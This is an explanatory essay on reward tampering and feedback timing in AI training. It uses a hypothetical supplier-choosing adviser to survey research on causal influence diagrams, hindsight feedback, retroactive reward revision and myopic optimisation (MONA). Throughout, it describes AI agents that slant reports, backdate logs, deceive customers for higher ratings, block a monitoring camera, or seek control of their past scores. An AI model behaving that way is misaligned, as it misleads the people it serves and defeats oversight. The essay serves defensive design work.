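| Through the written case and the manager's judgement | Present | Present |

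The adviser still has an incentive to sway the manager through the written case, because the manager has to read it to rate it. An adviser that writes "usually ships within the week" may get a higher rating than one that writes "late on three orders in ten", even when both describe the same supplier. Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that learn from one step's score at a time, and they also find that the incentive to sway the rater within the step remains.

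The paths the company wanted are also gone. Once the rating has been given, the adviser gains nothing by phoning the supplier about a late order, unless someone scores that separately. Its incentive to pick a punctual supplier now depends on whether the manager can recognise one from the bids.

The single-decision test can also mislead if the same manager rates many purchases. Some learning systems pair an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which scores them and learns to predict the reward. The actor's score comes from the critic and not from the state of the world, so under the single-decision test, the actor has no incentive to control that state. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that the actor still behaves as if it had one, because the critic keeps adjusting its scores to what happens. They suggest using the test only where nothing else adapts to the change under study.

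After ten purchases, the manager's day-0 ratings will reflect how the earlier suppliers seemed to turn out. The experienced manager then acts as a kind of critic, which gives the adviser some reason to choose well. But if the manager learned about those suppliers from slanted reports, the ratings will favour suppliers that look good in slanted reports. A company that moves the rating to day 0 should therefore still have someone other than the adviser keep the log.

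### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues draw reward tampering in a more general form. Their diagrams have several time steps, each with a state of the world S, an action A and a reward R. In the usual picture the reward function is a fixed rule outside the graph, so an action can affect the reward only through the state. They put the rule inside the graph as a circle, here called F, which can change from one step to the next:

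observed reward at step t = R(Sₜ; Fₜ)

intended reward at step t = R(Sₜ; F*)

F* is the reward function the designer intended. The reward function at the next step may depend on the current one, F*, the state and the agent's action, because users correct it and the agent can interfere with it. This gives the agent a second path to the reward, A₁ → F₂ → R₂, in addition to the intended path, A₁ → S₂ → R₂.

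The effect appears in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial rule rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects it. Two tiles hold the values of a rock and a diamond, and stepping on one flips its value between −1 and +1. The agent earns the most by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything. One diamond and two rocks then earn 3, whereas the user's rule would give −1. Walking around the user to avoid the correction also counts as tampering. The incentive to tamper disappears only in special cases, such as when the rule already gives every state the maximum reward.

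In the second model, the reward function is sound but receives information about the world only through observations. Another circle, here called V for view, represents how those observations relate to the facts that matter. The tampering path is A₁ → V₂ → O₂ → R₂, where O is the observation. In the grid version, the agent in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens and walks to the goal area. Some changes in the view are harmless, since the camera image changes whenever the agent turns its head. Tampering begins when the agent changes the relationship in a way that falls outside the range the designer intended.

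This second model also resolves the difficulty with the adviser's log, because the designer can add a circle for the log's accuracy, meaning the rule for recording deliveries. Honest influence then reaches the log through the true outcome, and backdating through the accuracy circle. If the warehouse keeps the log and the adviser cannot sway the clerk, no arrow runs from the recommendation to the accuracy circle. By the criterion, the adviser then has no incentive to influence the log's accuracy, even though the log itself is still on a path.

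An agent that relies on the same observations as its reward function has some reason to keep them accurate. If the adviser uses the log to decide which late orders to chase, backdating entries makes its own job harder. It loses this reason to keep the log accurate if it has a correct copy for itself.

When people's feedback trains the reward function, an agent can also influence the training. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this feedback tampering and class it as a form of reward-function tampering, because the function is what ends up wrong. In the adviser's case the manager does the work of a reward function, taking in documents and producing a number. Its possible interference then sorts as follows:

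| What the adviser does | What it changes | Kind of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Backdates late orders | The facts that reach the manager | Input |
| Leaves late orders out of the reports | The facts that reach the manager | Input |
| Persuades the manager that lateness hardly matters | How the manager turns facts into a rating | Reward function |
| Changes the number in the shared folder | The reward function's output | Reward function |
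| Slants reports that later train a reward model | The feedback behind a future reward function | Reward function, through feedback |

The two kinds of damage call for different checks. A company can test the manager's standards at any time by giving the manager an invented log and looking at the resulting rating, but checking the real log requires someone who knows what arrived at the warehouse. Reports that omit late orders and also play down lateness do both kinds of damage, so a company that tests only the manager's standards would miss the omissions.

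Both models take the intended task as fixed. Suppose a year of reports convinces the manager that price matters more than punctuality. The ratings may have drifted away from F*, or the company may now want something else, so that F* itself has changed. The models cannot represent the second possibility because they have no arrow from the agent's actions to F*. The same limitation applies to the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study that talked a user out of a film festival pass.

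### What the arrows leave out

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If the manager deletes the daily reports unread, the path through them creates no incentive, even though the arrow correctly shows what could happen. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that a diagram can establish only the absence of such an incentive. The "if" half of the theorem establishes only that, for any diagram with a path, some choice of probabilities and rewards would produce the incentive. This means that no other way of reading the same arrows could rule out the incentive for more variables.

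The arrows also don't show how strong each influence is, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge. If the manager starts visiting the loading bay, the diagram gains an arrow from the true outcome to the judgement but keeps all the old paths, however much weaker they have become. An adviser that sends 29 reports and one that sends a single report have the same diagram, so the designer needs at least rough numbers to compare them.

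A missing arrow is worse than an extra one because it can hide an incentive that exists. Data from past purchases may not reveal the mistake. If upbeat reports and high ratings go together, the reports might be swaying the manager, or a persuasive written case on day 0 might explain the rating while the reports just repeat that case. Everitt, Carey and colleagues show that two diagrams like these can fit the same records equally well but imply different incentives. To tell them apart, the company would have to alter some of the reports itself and see whether the ratings change.

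They add that the problem is less severe because many arrows follow directly from how the system was built. For the shared folder, the permissions determine whether the adviser can change the number. But most of the doubtful arrows in the adviser's diagram end at the manager's mind, and those don't follow from how the system was built. Diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. If an engineer gives the adviser access to the folder on day 12, the day-0 diagram is out of date.

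### Incentives that come from the learning algorithm

Reading incentives from a diagram requires assuming that training maximises the reward in the diamond. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, object that designers work with an algorithm in practice, and that it can be hard to tell which quantity, if any, the algorithm maximises. Training code may reweight its errors, add auxiliary tasks or run several optimisers at different speeds.

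They therefore work out incentives from the algorithm's own steps. The convergence incentive is toward the policy the algorithm finally settles on. The update incentive is the direction the next step pushes the policy on average. They call the updates aligned if, in every state, the average step does not lower the approval the user would truly give. For the adviser, the convergence incentive concerns what its reports will look like when training ends, and the update incentive concerns whether one more round of training makes a slanted report more likely.

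In their most striking example, an agent learns to tamper even though the action being evaluated has no causal path to the tampering. At each step the agent takes one action and asks the user to score a second action, the query, which it draws separately from the same policy. The algorithm then updates its estimate for the query only. The user's true score is 1 for the honest action and 0 for the tampering action, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to the score the algorithm receives. The query cannot affect this bonus, so a diagram with the query as its decision has no path through the bonus.

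Q-learning can still come to favour tampering, because the policy changes during training and affects both the query and the action taken. For example, suppose the policy picks the honest action 90% of the time in the first half of training and the tampering action 90% of the time in the second half. The average bonus is then 1 in the first half and 9 in the second, regardless of the query.

| Query action | Average score, honest half | Average score, tampering half | Average over all its queries | Average with each half counted equally |
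|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Tampering | 1 | 9 | 8.2 | 5 |

Within each half, the honest action scores 1 point higher than tampering. Over the whole of training it scores far lower, because the agent asks about the honest action mostly when the bonus is rare and about tampering mostly when the bonus is common. An importance sampling correction fixes this by making larger updates for queries that the policy was unlikely to choose. The last column shows the corrected scores for this example, with the honest action ahead again.

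Uesato and colleagues ran each version of the algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, the estimates favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs, compared with 15% of runs without it. When the agent asked about the action it had just taken, they did so in 0% of runs.

Neither diagram would have distinguished the corrected version from the uncorrected one, because they differ only in the size of their updates, which no node represents. If the query is the decision, no path leads through the bonus, and both versions look safe. Both look suspect if the decision is the whole policy, because a path then runs from the policy to the action, the bonus and the score. Some of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents gave points to the next day's agent even though their algorithm ignored future episodes, which would have surprised a designer who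 looked only at the objective.

Uesato and colleagues regard the two kinds of analysis as complementary, and the diagram is the sensible place to start. A designer can draw it before anyone writes training code, drop the schemes with an obvious tampering path, and save the harder analysis for the rest. The proofs by Uesato and colleagues also need assumptions, such as a bonus that does not depend on the query, and do not establish how a neural network will generalise to situations outside its training.

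The trained network may also behave in ways that neither analysis predicts. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, different motivations can produce behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards highly. A network might pursue reward for its own sake, follow a collection of habits, or hold some unrelated long-term goal. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that this account omits the effect of an AI's reflection, which might matter most. So an adviser rated on day 0 could still slant its reports, perhaps because it picked up a flattering style in earlier training, and an adviser rated on day 30 might never discover that slanting them raises its rating.

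*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls influence-diagram analysis descriptive and proposes measuring whether an incentive changes what an agent does. For example, a company could train one adviser whose rating depends on its reports and another whose rating does not, and compare how many late orders each leaves out of its reports.

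## Choosing whether to score before or after the consequences are known

Whether to rate the adviser on day 0 or on day 30 depends largely on how well the manager can judge a supplier before any parts arrive.

In foresight feedback, the evaluator judges an action before its consequences are known. This rewards whatever makes the manager expect good results, whether that is a good supplier or a well-written pitch for a bad one. In hindsight feedback, the evaluator judges the action after seeing its consequences, real or simulated. This corrects false expectations, because a manager who has counted six late orders no longer cares how confident the pitch sounded. But if the manager waits for real consequences, the adviser has a month, and an incentive, to shape what the manager sees on day 30.

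### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues, whose shopping chatbots learned to please customers with false claims, define the two kinds of feedback mathematically. Let U be how well things turn out for the user, summed over time. Both definitions take an average of U, but over different beliefs about the world:

foresight value = average of U, using the user's beliefs after the conversation

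hindsight value = average of U, using a world model's beliefs

Suppose a reliable supplier is worth 8 to the company and an unreliable one is worth 2. After reading the adviser's pitch, the manager thinks the supplier is 90% likely to be reliable, so the foresight value is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. A world model, which is a program that predicts what will happen, estimates the chance at 40% when given only the supplier's past delivery records, so the hindsight value is 4.4. A more glowing pitch could raise the foresight value to 8 but would not change the hindsight value.

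The pitch can still change the hindsight value by changing what the manager does. If an honest pitch leads the manager to sign with a better supplier, the hindsight value goes up. Liang and colleagues want the conversation to count only through the decisions that follow from it.

They also calculate how much hindsight is enough. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences and the discount factor is γ, later consequences can account for at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. For an open-ended supply contract with one step per day, 30 days of hindsight leaves up to 73% of that difference unseen when γ is 0.99, and up to 4% when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99, the manager would have to watch for about 300 days to reduce this to 5%.

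This result favours long delays, but it assumes that the evaluator sees those N steps as they happened. That assumption fails if the adviser keeps the delivery log, and a longer delay gives the adviser more entries to falsify.

### What hindsight did for the shopping chatbots

Liang and colleagues tested hindsight on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could read the full table of features. Some entries were marked as unspecified, so to be honest the chatbot sometimes had to tell the customer that the information was unavailable.

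The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, while Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and also served as the world model. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and set aside another 1,200 examples for testing. In each comparison, the simulated customer dealt with two chatbots and picked the one that gave better service. Under immediate feedback, the customer picked straight after the conversations. Under partial hindsight, the customer first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. Under oracle hindsight, the customer received the full information.

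The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. PPO trains a reward model on the comparisons and then trains the chatbot to score well on it, while DPO trains the chatbot directly on the stored comparisons. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing, and its maximum is 1.

| Training | Satisfaction, immediate feedback | True utility, immediate feedback | Satisfaction, partial hindsight | True utility, partial hindsight |
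|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers who used the chatbots trained on immediate feedback would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight feedback made the advice useful, though its true utility of 0.18 was still far below 1. A company that compared the chatbots only by customer satisfaction would have chosen the harmful ones. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction while lowering true utility, and hindsight feedback raised true utility.

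The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each person had a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots by choosing from a menu of prepared replies, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
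|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for designing a feedback scheme. Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same, so day-0 ratings would not have revealed which one was misleading them. The first rating correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback.

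Participants in this study did not receive a television, and the outcome was an on-screen message that the chatbot could not alter. The results are therefore good evidence that people correct their ratings when they learn the truth from an independent source, which the adviser's manager does not have.

Training on the shopping task alone also changed how the chatbots behaved elsewhere. On TrustLLM, a set of tests for trustworthiness, the average score for avoiding made-up facts was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight. The share of requests for private information that the model refused was 0.62, 0.58 and 0.71, in the same order. Other gains were smaller. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, the scores were 0.57, 0.50 and 0.58, so hindsight mostly avoided the damage that immediate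 feedback did.

Almost all of the training evidence depends on a language model that simulates the customer. To check the simulation, the researchers showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. In all ten, the majority preferred the same store as the simulated customer, and the simulated customer's actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the match is close enough that using a simulated customer probably didn't cause the large differences in utility.

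Partial hindsight can miss a false claim about an option the customer didn't choose, and waiting longer would not fix this. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight told the customer that the $950 model was the only one with them. The customer bought it and found that it did have adjustable racks, so had no reason to complain. By the researchers' formula, the purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81.

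The adviser's manager is in the same position on day 30. The manager knows how the chosen supplier performed but not how the rejected ones would have, so an adviser that always recommends an adequate but expensive supplier can keep earning good ratings. A simulation can show the evaluator how each of the other bidders would have performed, which waiting longer would not reveal.

### Simulating the outcome instead of waiting

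Simulated hindsight does not require anyone to wait. For the adviser, it might work like this:

1. The adviser reads the bids and writes its recommendation.
2. The manager, or a program playing the manager, picks a supplier.
3. A simulator receives the name of that supplier and its past delivery records, but not the adviser's pitch, and generates 30 days of deliveries.
4. The evaluator sees those deliveries and rates the recommendation.
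5. The training program copies the rating.

All of this can happen on day 0. Between the recommendation and the rating, the adviser writes no reports and keeps no log that it could slant. The third step is essential. Liang and colleagues note that a designer can keep the simulator independent of the conversation by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The pitch can then affect the simulated deliveries only by changing which supplier the manager picks, which is the effect the company wants.

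The adviser can still sway the evaluator through what it says, because in the experiments the evaluator judged the conversation as well as the outcome. If the pitch says that every supplier runs late in winter, the evaluator may forgive six late orders in the simulation. The company could prevent this by showing the evaluator only the deliveries, but then the adviser would get no credit for explaining its reasons clearly.

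#### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do not encourage deception, because they do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user. That holds for how an adviser describes a supplier, but the errors can still affect which supplier it learns to recommend. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one supplier always delivers on time, the adviser earns high ratings for recommending that supplier, and training reinforces the habit. This is gaming rather than tampering, and it can be fixed by improving the simulator.

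The method also worked with a weaker simulator in the shopping task. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the Llama-2-7B chatbot's own model, true utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 that immediate feedback produced. But the task only required the simulator to determine whether a product met a stated requirement. Predicting a month of deliveries from a supplier the company has never used is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations will need more elaborate simulations.

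#### When the agent can influence the simulator

Suppose the company retrains the simulator every quarter on the delivery log, which the adviser keeps. Backdated entries would then make the simulator's predictions about certain suppliers too optimistic, and the adviser's later recommendations of those suppliers would earn higher ratings. Training would not normally credit one purchase's false entries with the next quarter's ratings. But some of the Q-learning agents in Krueger and colleagues' experiment learned to benefit later episodes, so it is safer to train the simulator on the warehouse's own records.

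The same caution applies if the adviser and the simulator are the same neural network, because each training step that changes the adviser also changes the simulator, possibly toward predictions that favor the advice the adviser tends to give. Using a frozen copy of the network as the simulator prevents this.

The company also needs a way to train the simulator to forecast a month ahead. *Recursive forecasting*, Arun's 2026 proposal on the Redwood Research blog, describes a model whose trainers checked forecasts of up to about a month against what happened, but graded longer forecasts immediately on how good they looked. Arun expects such a model to give polished but inaccurate answers to longer-range questions, even when it could do better.

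Arun's remedy is a chain of short forecasts. On day 0 the model predicts the forecast it will make on day 10, which will itself predict its day 20 forecast of the number of punctual deliveries. On day 10 the trainers compare the first forecast with the new one and reward the model for a close match, and they do the same on day 20. On day 30 they compare the last forecast with the actual count. Each forecast gets its reward within ten days, and because the last one is scored against the actual count, the earlier ones should come to match it too. A consistent bias can add up along the chain, although training penalises it at every step.

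The proposal includes no experiments. Arun warns that the chain depends on an honest count on day 30, and that forecasts that influence events can make themselves come true, especially if the AI also acts between forecasts. Arun also warns that forecasts from such a chain become much less reliable when developers train another policy to score well on them, as they do in simulated hindsight. A company that builds its simulator this way should therefore keep checking it against real deliveries, especially from the suppliers the adviser has begun to favour.

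### The case against real hindsight

The problem with waiting discussed so far is that the adviser controls the facts. Waiting has another problem even when every fact the evaluator receives is true, which came up in a debate about how to make AI systems report what they know.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* describes an AI that guards a vault and understands far more about what is happening than its owners can see on camera. The research problem is to make the AI answer their questions honestly. In the narrow version, it only has to reveal facts a person could understand, such as whether the people on the screen are really safe. Applied to the adviser, a full solution would expose every backdated order and every late delivery missing from a report. Even then, it might not be safe for the manager to wait until day 30.

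In the report's counterexample, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement for one particular viewer. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. If asked then, the viewer would say the advertisement led to a great outcome. The viewer is alive and well, the cameras are accurate, and the viewer finds nothing wrong with their own reasoning when they look back over it.

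Suppose a company trains an AI by letting it act, waiting, and rewarding whatever people approve of afterwards. The AI can earn approval by improving the outcome or by changing what people approve of, and training will reinforce whichever works more reliably. Honest answers about the outcome don't distinguish between the two, because the paperclips exist and the viewer sincerely likes them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* points out that making people happy with a result may be much easier than achieving a good one, for example when a good one requires making money in a competitive economy.

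Foresight feedback blocks the second route because the viewer gives a judgement before seeing the advertisement, and would reject a predicted life spent making paperclips. The viewer needs good predictions, which a model can learn to make from the outcomes of past actions, so hindsight can still inform what the viewer is shown even though the viewer decides beforehand whether the result is desirable.

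Foresight loses this protection if the judge defers to the people in the prediction. If the manager on day 0 reads a forecast that "the manager will be delighted on day 30" and gives a 9, the day-30 manager, whom the adviser has had a month to influence, has in effect set the score. The adviser can influence the score in the same way if the forecast shows the adviser's future reports instead of the deliveries that will arrive. The temptation to defer grows as the future becomes harder to understand, because a contented person is easier to recognise than a good outcome in an unfamiliar world. A simulator for the adviser should therefore list the predicted deliveries, and the manager should decide how good they are.

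#### Finding influence that nobody can see

Sometimes a person cannot tell in advance which advertisement is dangerous. *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests comparing the many possible versions of the viewer, each of whom saw a different advertisement. The viewer had no strong preference among the advertisements beforehand, yet nearly all of these versions think a life of making paperclips would be bad. Only the one who saw the marketer's choice disagrees, and that disagreement reveals the problem even if no one understands how the advertisement worked.

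The report also gives a case where this comparison goes wrong. If people stayed sane in only one kind of atmosphere and slowly lost their minds in every other, sane people would be a minority across the many possible atmospheres, and the comparison would favour the insane majority. The report therefore proposes presuming in favour of conditions like those people are used to, though it treats the whole approach as a best guess that needs much more work.

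A company could run a small version of the comparison by giving each of ten managers a differently written set of reports on the same month of deliveries. If nine managers give a 5 and one gives an 8, the way that manager's reports were written probably raised the score. But if nine give an 8 and one gives a 5, the lone manager may have received the only reports that listed the late orders, so someone still has to check the reports against the warehouse records before trusting the majority.

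#### How much this matters for a 30-day rating

The paperclip argument assumes an agent that can choose, from many possible actions, one that will change a person's values years later. The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment barely changed people's views in eight weeks. Over a month, the adviser is much more likely to mislead the manager about deliveries than to change what the manager wants from a supplier. The argument will become stronger as agents get better at predicting people.

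Indirect routes also matter before agents reach that level. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, scoring the model's first step by a later decision led it to hide an applicant's nationality.

The manager can easily protect the standards by writing them down on day 0, so that a month of reports suggesting that lateness hardly matters cannot change the score. For example, a rule might start at 8 points and subtract half a point for each late order. On day 30 someone counts the late orders and applies the rule, so a supplier that delivered 14 of 20 orders on time gets a 5.

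Someone other than the adviser still has to supply the count. Because the rule is fixed, it ignores broken parts unless the manager thought to include them. It also stops the manager from using anything worthwhile learned during the month, such as the fact that a port strike delayed every supplier equally. The manager could allow exceptions for events that an outside source confirms, but each new kind of exception gives the adviser something to argue for.

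### Scoring at once and revising later

Waiting 30 days for each reward slows training, so a company may prefer to give a provisional score on day 0 and revise it once the consequences are known. Spotify's podcast recommender can safely do something similar because, after making a recommendation, it only observes, whereas the adviser acts throughout the month.

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company that trains a powerful model on human feedback across many tasks. In the comments, PeterMcCluskey suggested that such a model would probably care mostly about near-term results, because companies would favour training they can do quickly. Cotra replied that editing rewards retroactively is "actually pretty default", even when episodes last only an hour. The company can reward each episode immediately, using its best guess,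 and keep revising the reward as it learns more. This doesn't slow the company down, and it produces a model that plans further ahead.

The arithmetic shows why. Suppose a simple policy-gradient algorithm makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to its score. Let r₀ be the provisional score, r₁ the revised score, α the size of a training step, and g the direction that makes the recommendation more likely:

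first update = α × r₀ × g

correction = α × (r₁ − r₀) × g

total = α × r₁ × g

The provisional score cancels out once the correction is applied. Suppose a manager gives a slick recommendation an 8 and a plain one a 6 on day 0, then revises the scores to 4 and 7 on day 30. Training at first pushes harder toward the slick recommendation, by 2 points, but after the corrections the total push favours the plain one by 3, as if the manager had given no rating until day 30. The match is exact only if the network has not changed in the meantime, since g depends on the current network, but the final scores still dominate if it has.

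The incentive therefore extends to the last revision, even with one-hour episodes and a discount factor of zero. If the company may revise a score at any time, the feedback delay has no fixed end, and any event before training finishes can affect the reward.

Cotra adds that a model with enough understanding of its training would accept a low score now if the company were likely to raise it later. It might also give up an easy high score that the company would later reduce. Both behaviours are useful when the late revisions are accurate. For example, an adviser does what the company wants when it picks a supplier whose pitch is dull but whose deliveries arrive on time. But the same training also rewards an adviser that keeps trying to influence the manager until the score is revised.

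Carl Shulman, whom others in the thread credit with raising the issue, argued that retroactive editing undermines short-sightedness as a safety measure. Even an AI that only does short tasks would have a reason to care about who controls its past scores. It might want to raise them all to the maximum, and it might also worry that other AIs would seize control without its help and lower its scores as punishment. In the adviser's more modest case, the file that holds last spring's ratings remains worth tampering with while the company can still revise them.

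Another commenter, Not Relevant, objected that a model might have learned to value the things people reward, such as not hurting anyone, without valuing the reward itself. Such a model would not care whether someone edited the number. Cotra answered that the argument holds even if a model doesn't want reward for its own sake, because each late correction favours models that give more weight to distant results, whatever they value about those results. Not Relevant accepted that editing would lengthen a model's horizon, but doubted that this alone would give it harmful aims. Neither side offered experimental evidence. The point they agreed on still matters for designing the adviser's training, because an adviser with a longer horizon has more reason to use the reports, whether or not it cares about the number in the file.

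Revising scores helps when misconduct is discovered late. If an auditor finds on day 45 that the adviser backdated six orders, the company can change its score from 8 to 0. Cotra's post observes, about a far more capable model, that such penalties encourage it to avoid acts that people could later discover and punish. They don't discourage acts that would prevent the correction. For example, the adviser would keep its 8 if it had also altered the warehouse's copy of the records.

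Allowing only downward revisions doesn't solve this problem, because the adviser still gains by hiding whatever would lower the score. A fixed deadline is more useful because it limits how many reports the adviser can write before the score is final. If the manager can revise until day 60, that number rises from 29 to about 59, and the expected gain from influence in the earlier toy calculation rises from 0.31 to 0.38. The company could also allow only revisions based on evidence from the warehouse or an auditor, which would stop later reports from affecting the score directly.

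Provisional scores can also cause a problem at the end of training. If the company makes one purchase a day for a year and stops training on the last day, about 30 of the 365 recommendations, or 8%, will still have only their day-0 scores. These are also the most recent recommendations, so the final version of the adviser may have drifted back toward slick pitches. The company can avoid this by waiting for the final scores before training on the last month's recommendations.

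### Deciding which to use

The choice depends mainly on whether the evaluator can judge the action in advance, and on who supplies the facts if the evaluator waits. For an established supplier with years of delivery records, the company can simulate the month and rate the adviser on day 0. A new supplier has too few records for a useful simulation, so the manager may have to wait, with the scoring rule already written and the warehouse counting the deliveries. Without a usable simulator or an independent count, rating the adviser's reasoning immediately is probably safer than a day-30 rating based on the adviser's own log, though the company should expect to end up with mediocre suppliers.

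| Option | What it rewards | Main opening for the agent | Use it when | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate score | Whatever makes the evaluator expect a good result | The pitch itself | The evaluator can judge quality from the action alone | Check a sample of ratings against later outcomes |
| Simulated hindsight | Choices that do well in the simulation | The simulator's errors, and any data the agent supplies to it | Independent records support good forecasts | Hide the pitch from the simulator and freeze it during training |
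| Real hindsight | Whatever looks good to the evaluator afterwards | Everything the evaluator sees or comes to believe during the wait | Forecasts are poor and an independent source can report the outcome | Write the scoring rule beforehand and keep the agent away from the records |
| Immediate score, revised later | Mostly whatever the last revision rewards | The same as real hindsight, for as long as revisions are possible | Training cannot wait and the later facts come from an independent source | Set a deadline and treat the delay as lasting until then |

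## Limiting how far ahead the agent is optimised

The manager can avoid the thirty-day wait by scoring each day's work on the same day. But ordinary training would count Friday's score towards Monday's report, so the agent would still gain from writing a Monday report that puts the manager in a generous mood for the week. Myopic optimisation removes that incentive by training each action only on its own score.

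### One score for each action

Ordinary training aims for the highest return, which from step i onward is

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term, the score for the action itself, as if γ were 0.

Suppose an honest report on day 3 earns a 6. A slanted one earns a 5, because the manager finds it vague, but raises each of the next ten daily scores by 0.5. Without discounting, slanting gains 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 points, so ordinary training reinforces it. Myopic training counts only the lost point, so it discourages slanting. Unlike a penalty for slanting, this works even if nobody detects the slant.

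If the manager enjoys good news and immediately gives the slanted report a 7, myopic training reinforces the slanting too. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking, as opposed to multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent gets the high return only by combining at least two steps. They argue that single-step hacking is easier to catch, because one action offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and usually has less effect on the world.

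Myopic training also removes the adviser's reason to phone the supplier about an order due next week, since the call earns nothing today.

### Getting the foresight from the overseer

Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), gives the agent a reason to make the call by putting a forecast into the score:

score for an action = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. In practice, an overseer may give one number that covers both. If tidying a spreadsheet earns 1 + 0 and phoning the supplier earns 0 + 3, myopic training favours the call.

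The agent takes actions that pay off later, but it relies on the overseer to predict those payoffs. An action whose payoff the overseer can't foresee gets no approval, whether it is a good idea or the first step of a harmful plan. The agent can still learn long plans, provided each step looks sensible to the overseer when the agent takes it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent is optimal if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy. They also prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. The manager can therefore train an adviser that does better than a copy of the manager would. Both results measure performance by the reward as the designer specified it, so neither result shows that the agent is safe.

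The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Within that limit, the overseer can ask the agent to explain itself, consult other models or commission a research project. A panel could even spend a month deciding Monday's score, as long as it learned nothing about that month's events and the adviser could not contact it. The score would arrive late, but the adviser would have no way to influence it in the meantime. However, asking for an explanation gives the agent another way to oversell the action within the step.

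### Which variables the agent has a reason to control

The causal influence diagrams for MONA and ordinary training have the same states and actions. In both, an action aᵢ changes the state sᵢ, which produces that step's scores and affects later states. They differ in which scores count as the agent's reward when it chooses aᵢ.

| Training | The agent choosing aᵢ can have a control incentive on |
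|---|---|
| Ordinary | Every state from sᵢ to the end, and every reward from rᵢ to the end |
| MONA | Only sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ |

Farquhar and colleagues prove this with the path criterion. In ordinary training, the path aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ connects the action aᵢ to every later reward rⱼ through all the states in between. With MONA, the action still affects later states, but no path leads from those states to a reward credited to that action.

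The adviser's score on day 5 depends on the manager's opinion that day, so the adviser has an incentive to influence that opinion through its report. The same report may still affect the manager's opinion on day 20, but the adviser has no reason to cause or prevent that. If a careless report would leave the manager confused for weeks, the adviser can be discouraged from writing it only if the manager foresees the confusion on day 5.

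The theorem also depends on the diagram having no arrow from later states to the approval, which the designer has to ensure. If the manager waits until day 30 to approve the day-5 report, later states can affect the approval, so the agent again has an incentive to influence everything the manager sees in between.

### The camera gridworld

The clearest test of MONA uses a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can earn reward for pushing in both.

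The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The intended reward, which the agent never receives, is 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. The returns below assume that the intended plan takes 8 steps and the tampering plan takes 20.

| Plan | Observed return | Return under the intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push in one box | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 0.92 |
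| Block the camera, then push in both | 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 | 1 − 1 − 0.20 = −0.20 |

The step penalty would outweigh the gain from tampering only if tampering took 100 more steps than the intended plan, and no episode lasts that long. An agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore block the camera whenever it has time.

The researchers worked out the best policy for the intended reward, then set the approval for each action to that policy's expected return from the state the action led to. Suppose the agent is 8 steps from scoring. A move in the right direction leaves 7 steps and earns −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92, while a move in the wrong direction leaves 9 and earns −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90. The agent can find its way to the hole by comparing only the scores for its next move. Setting up the camera trick takes it off that route, and the second box adds nothing to the approval.

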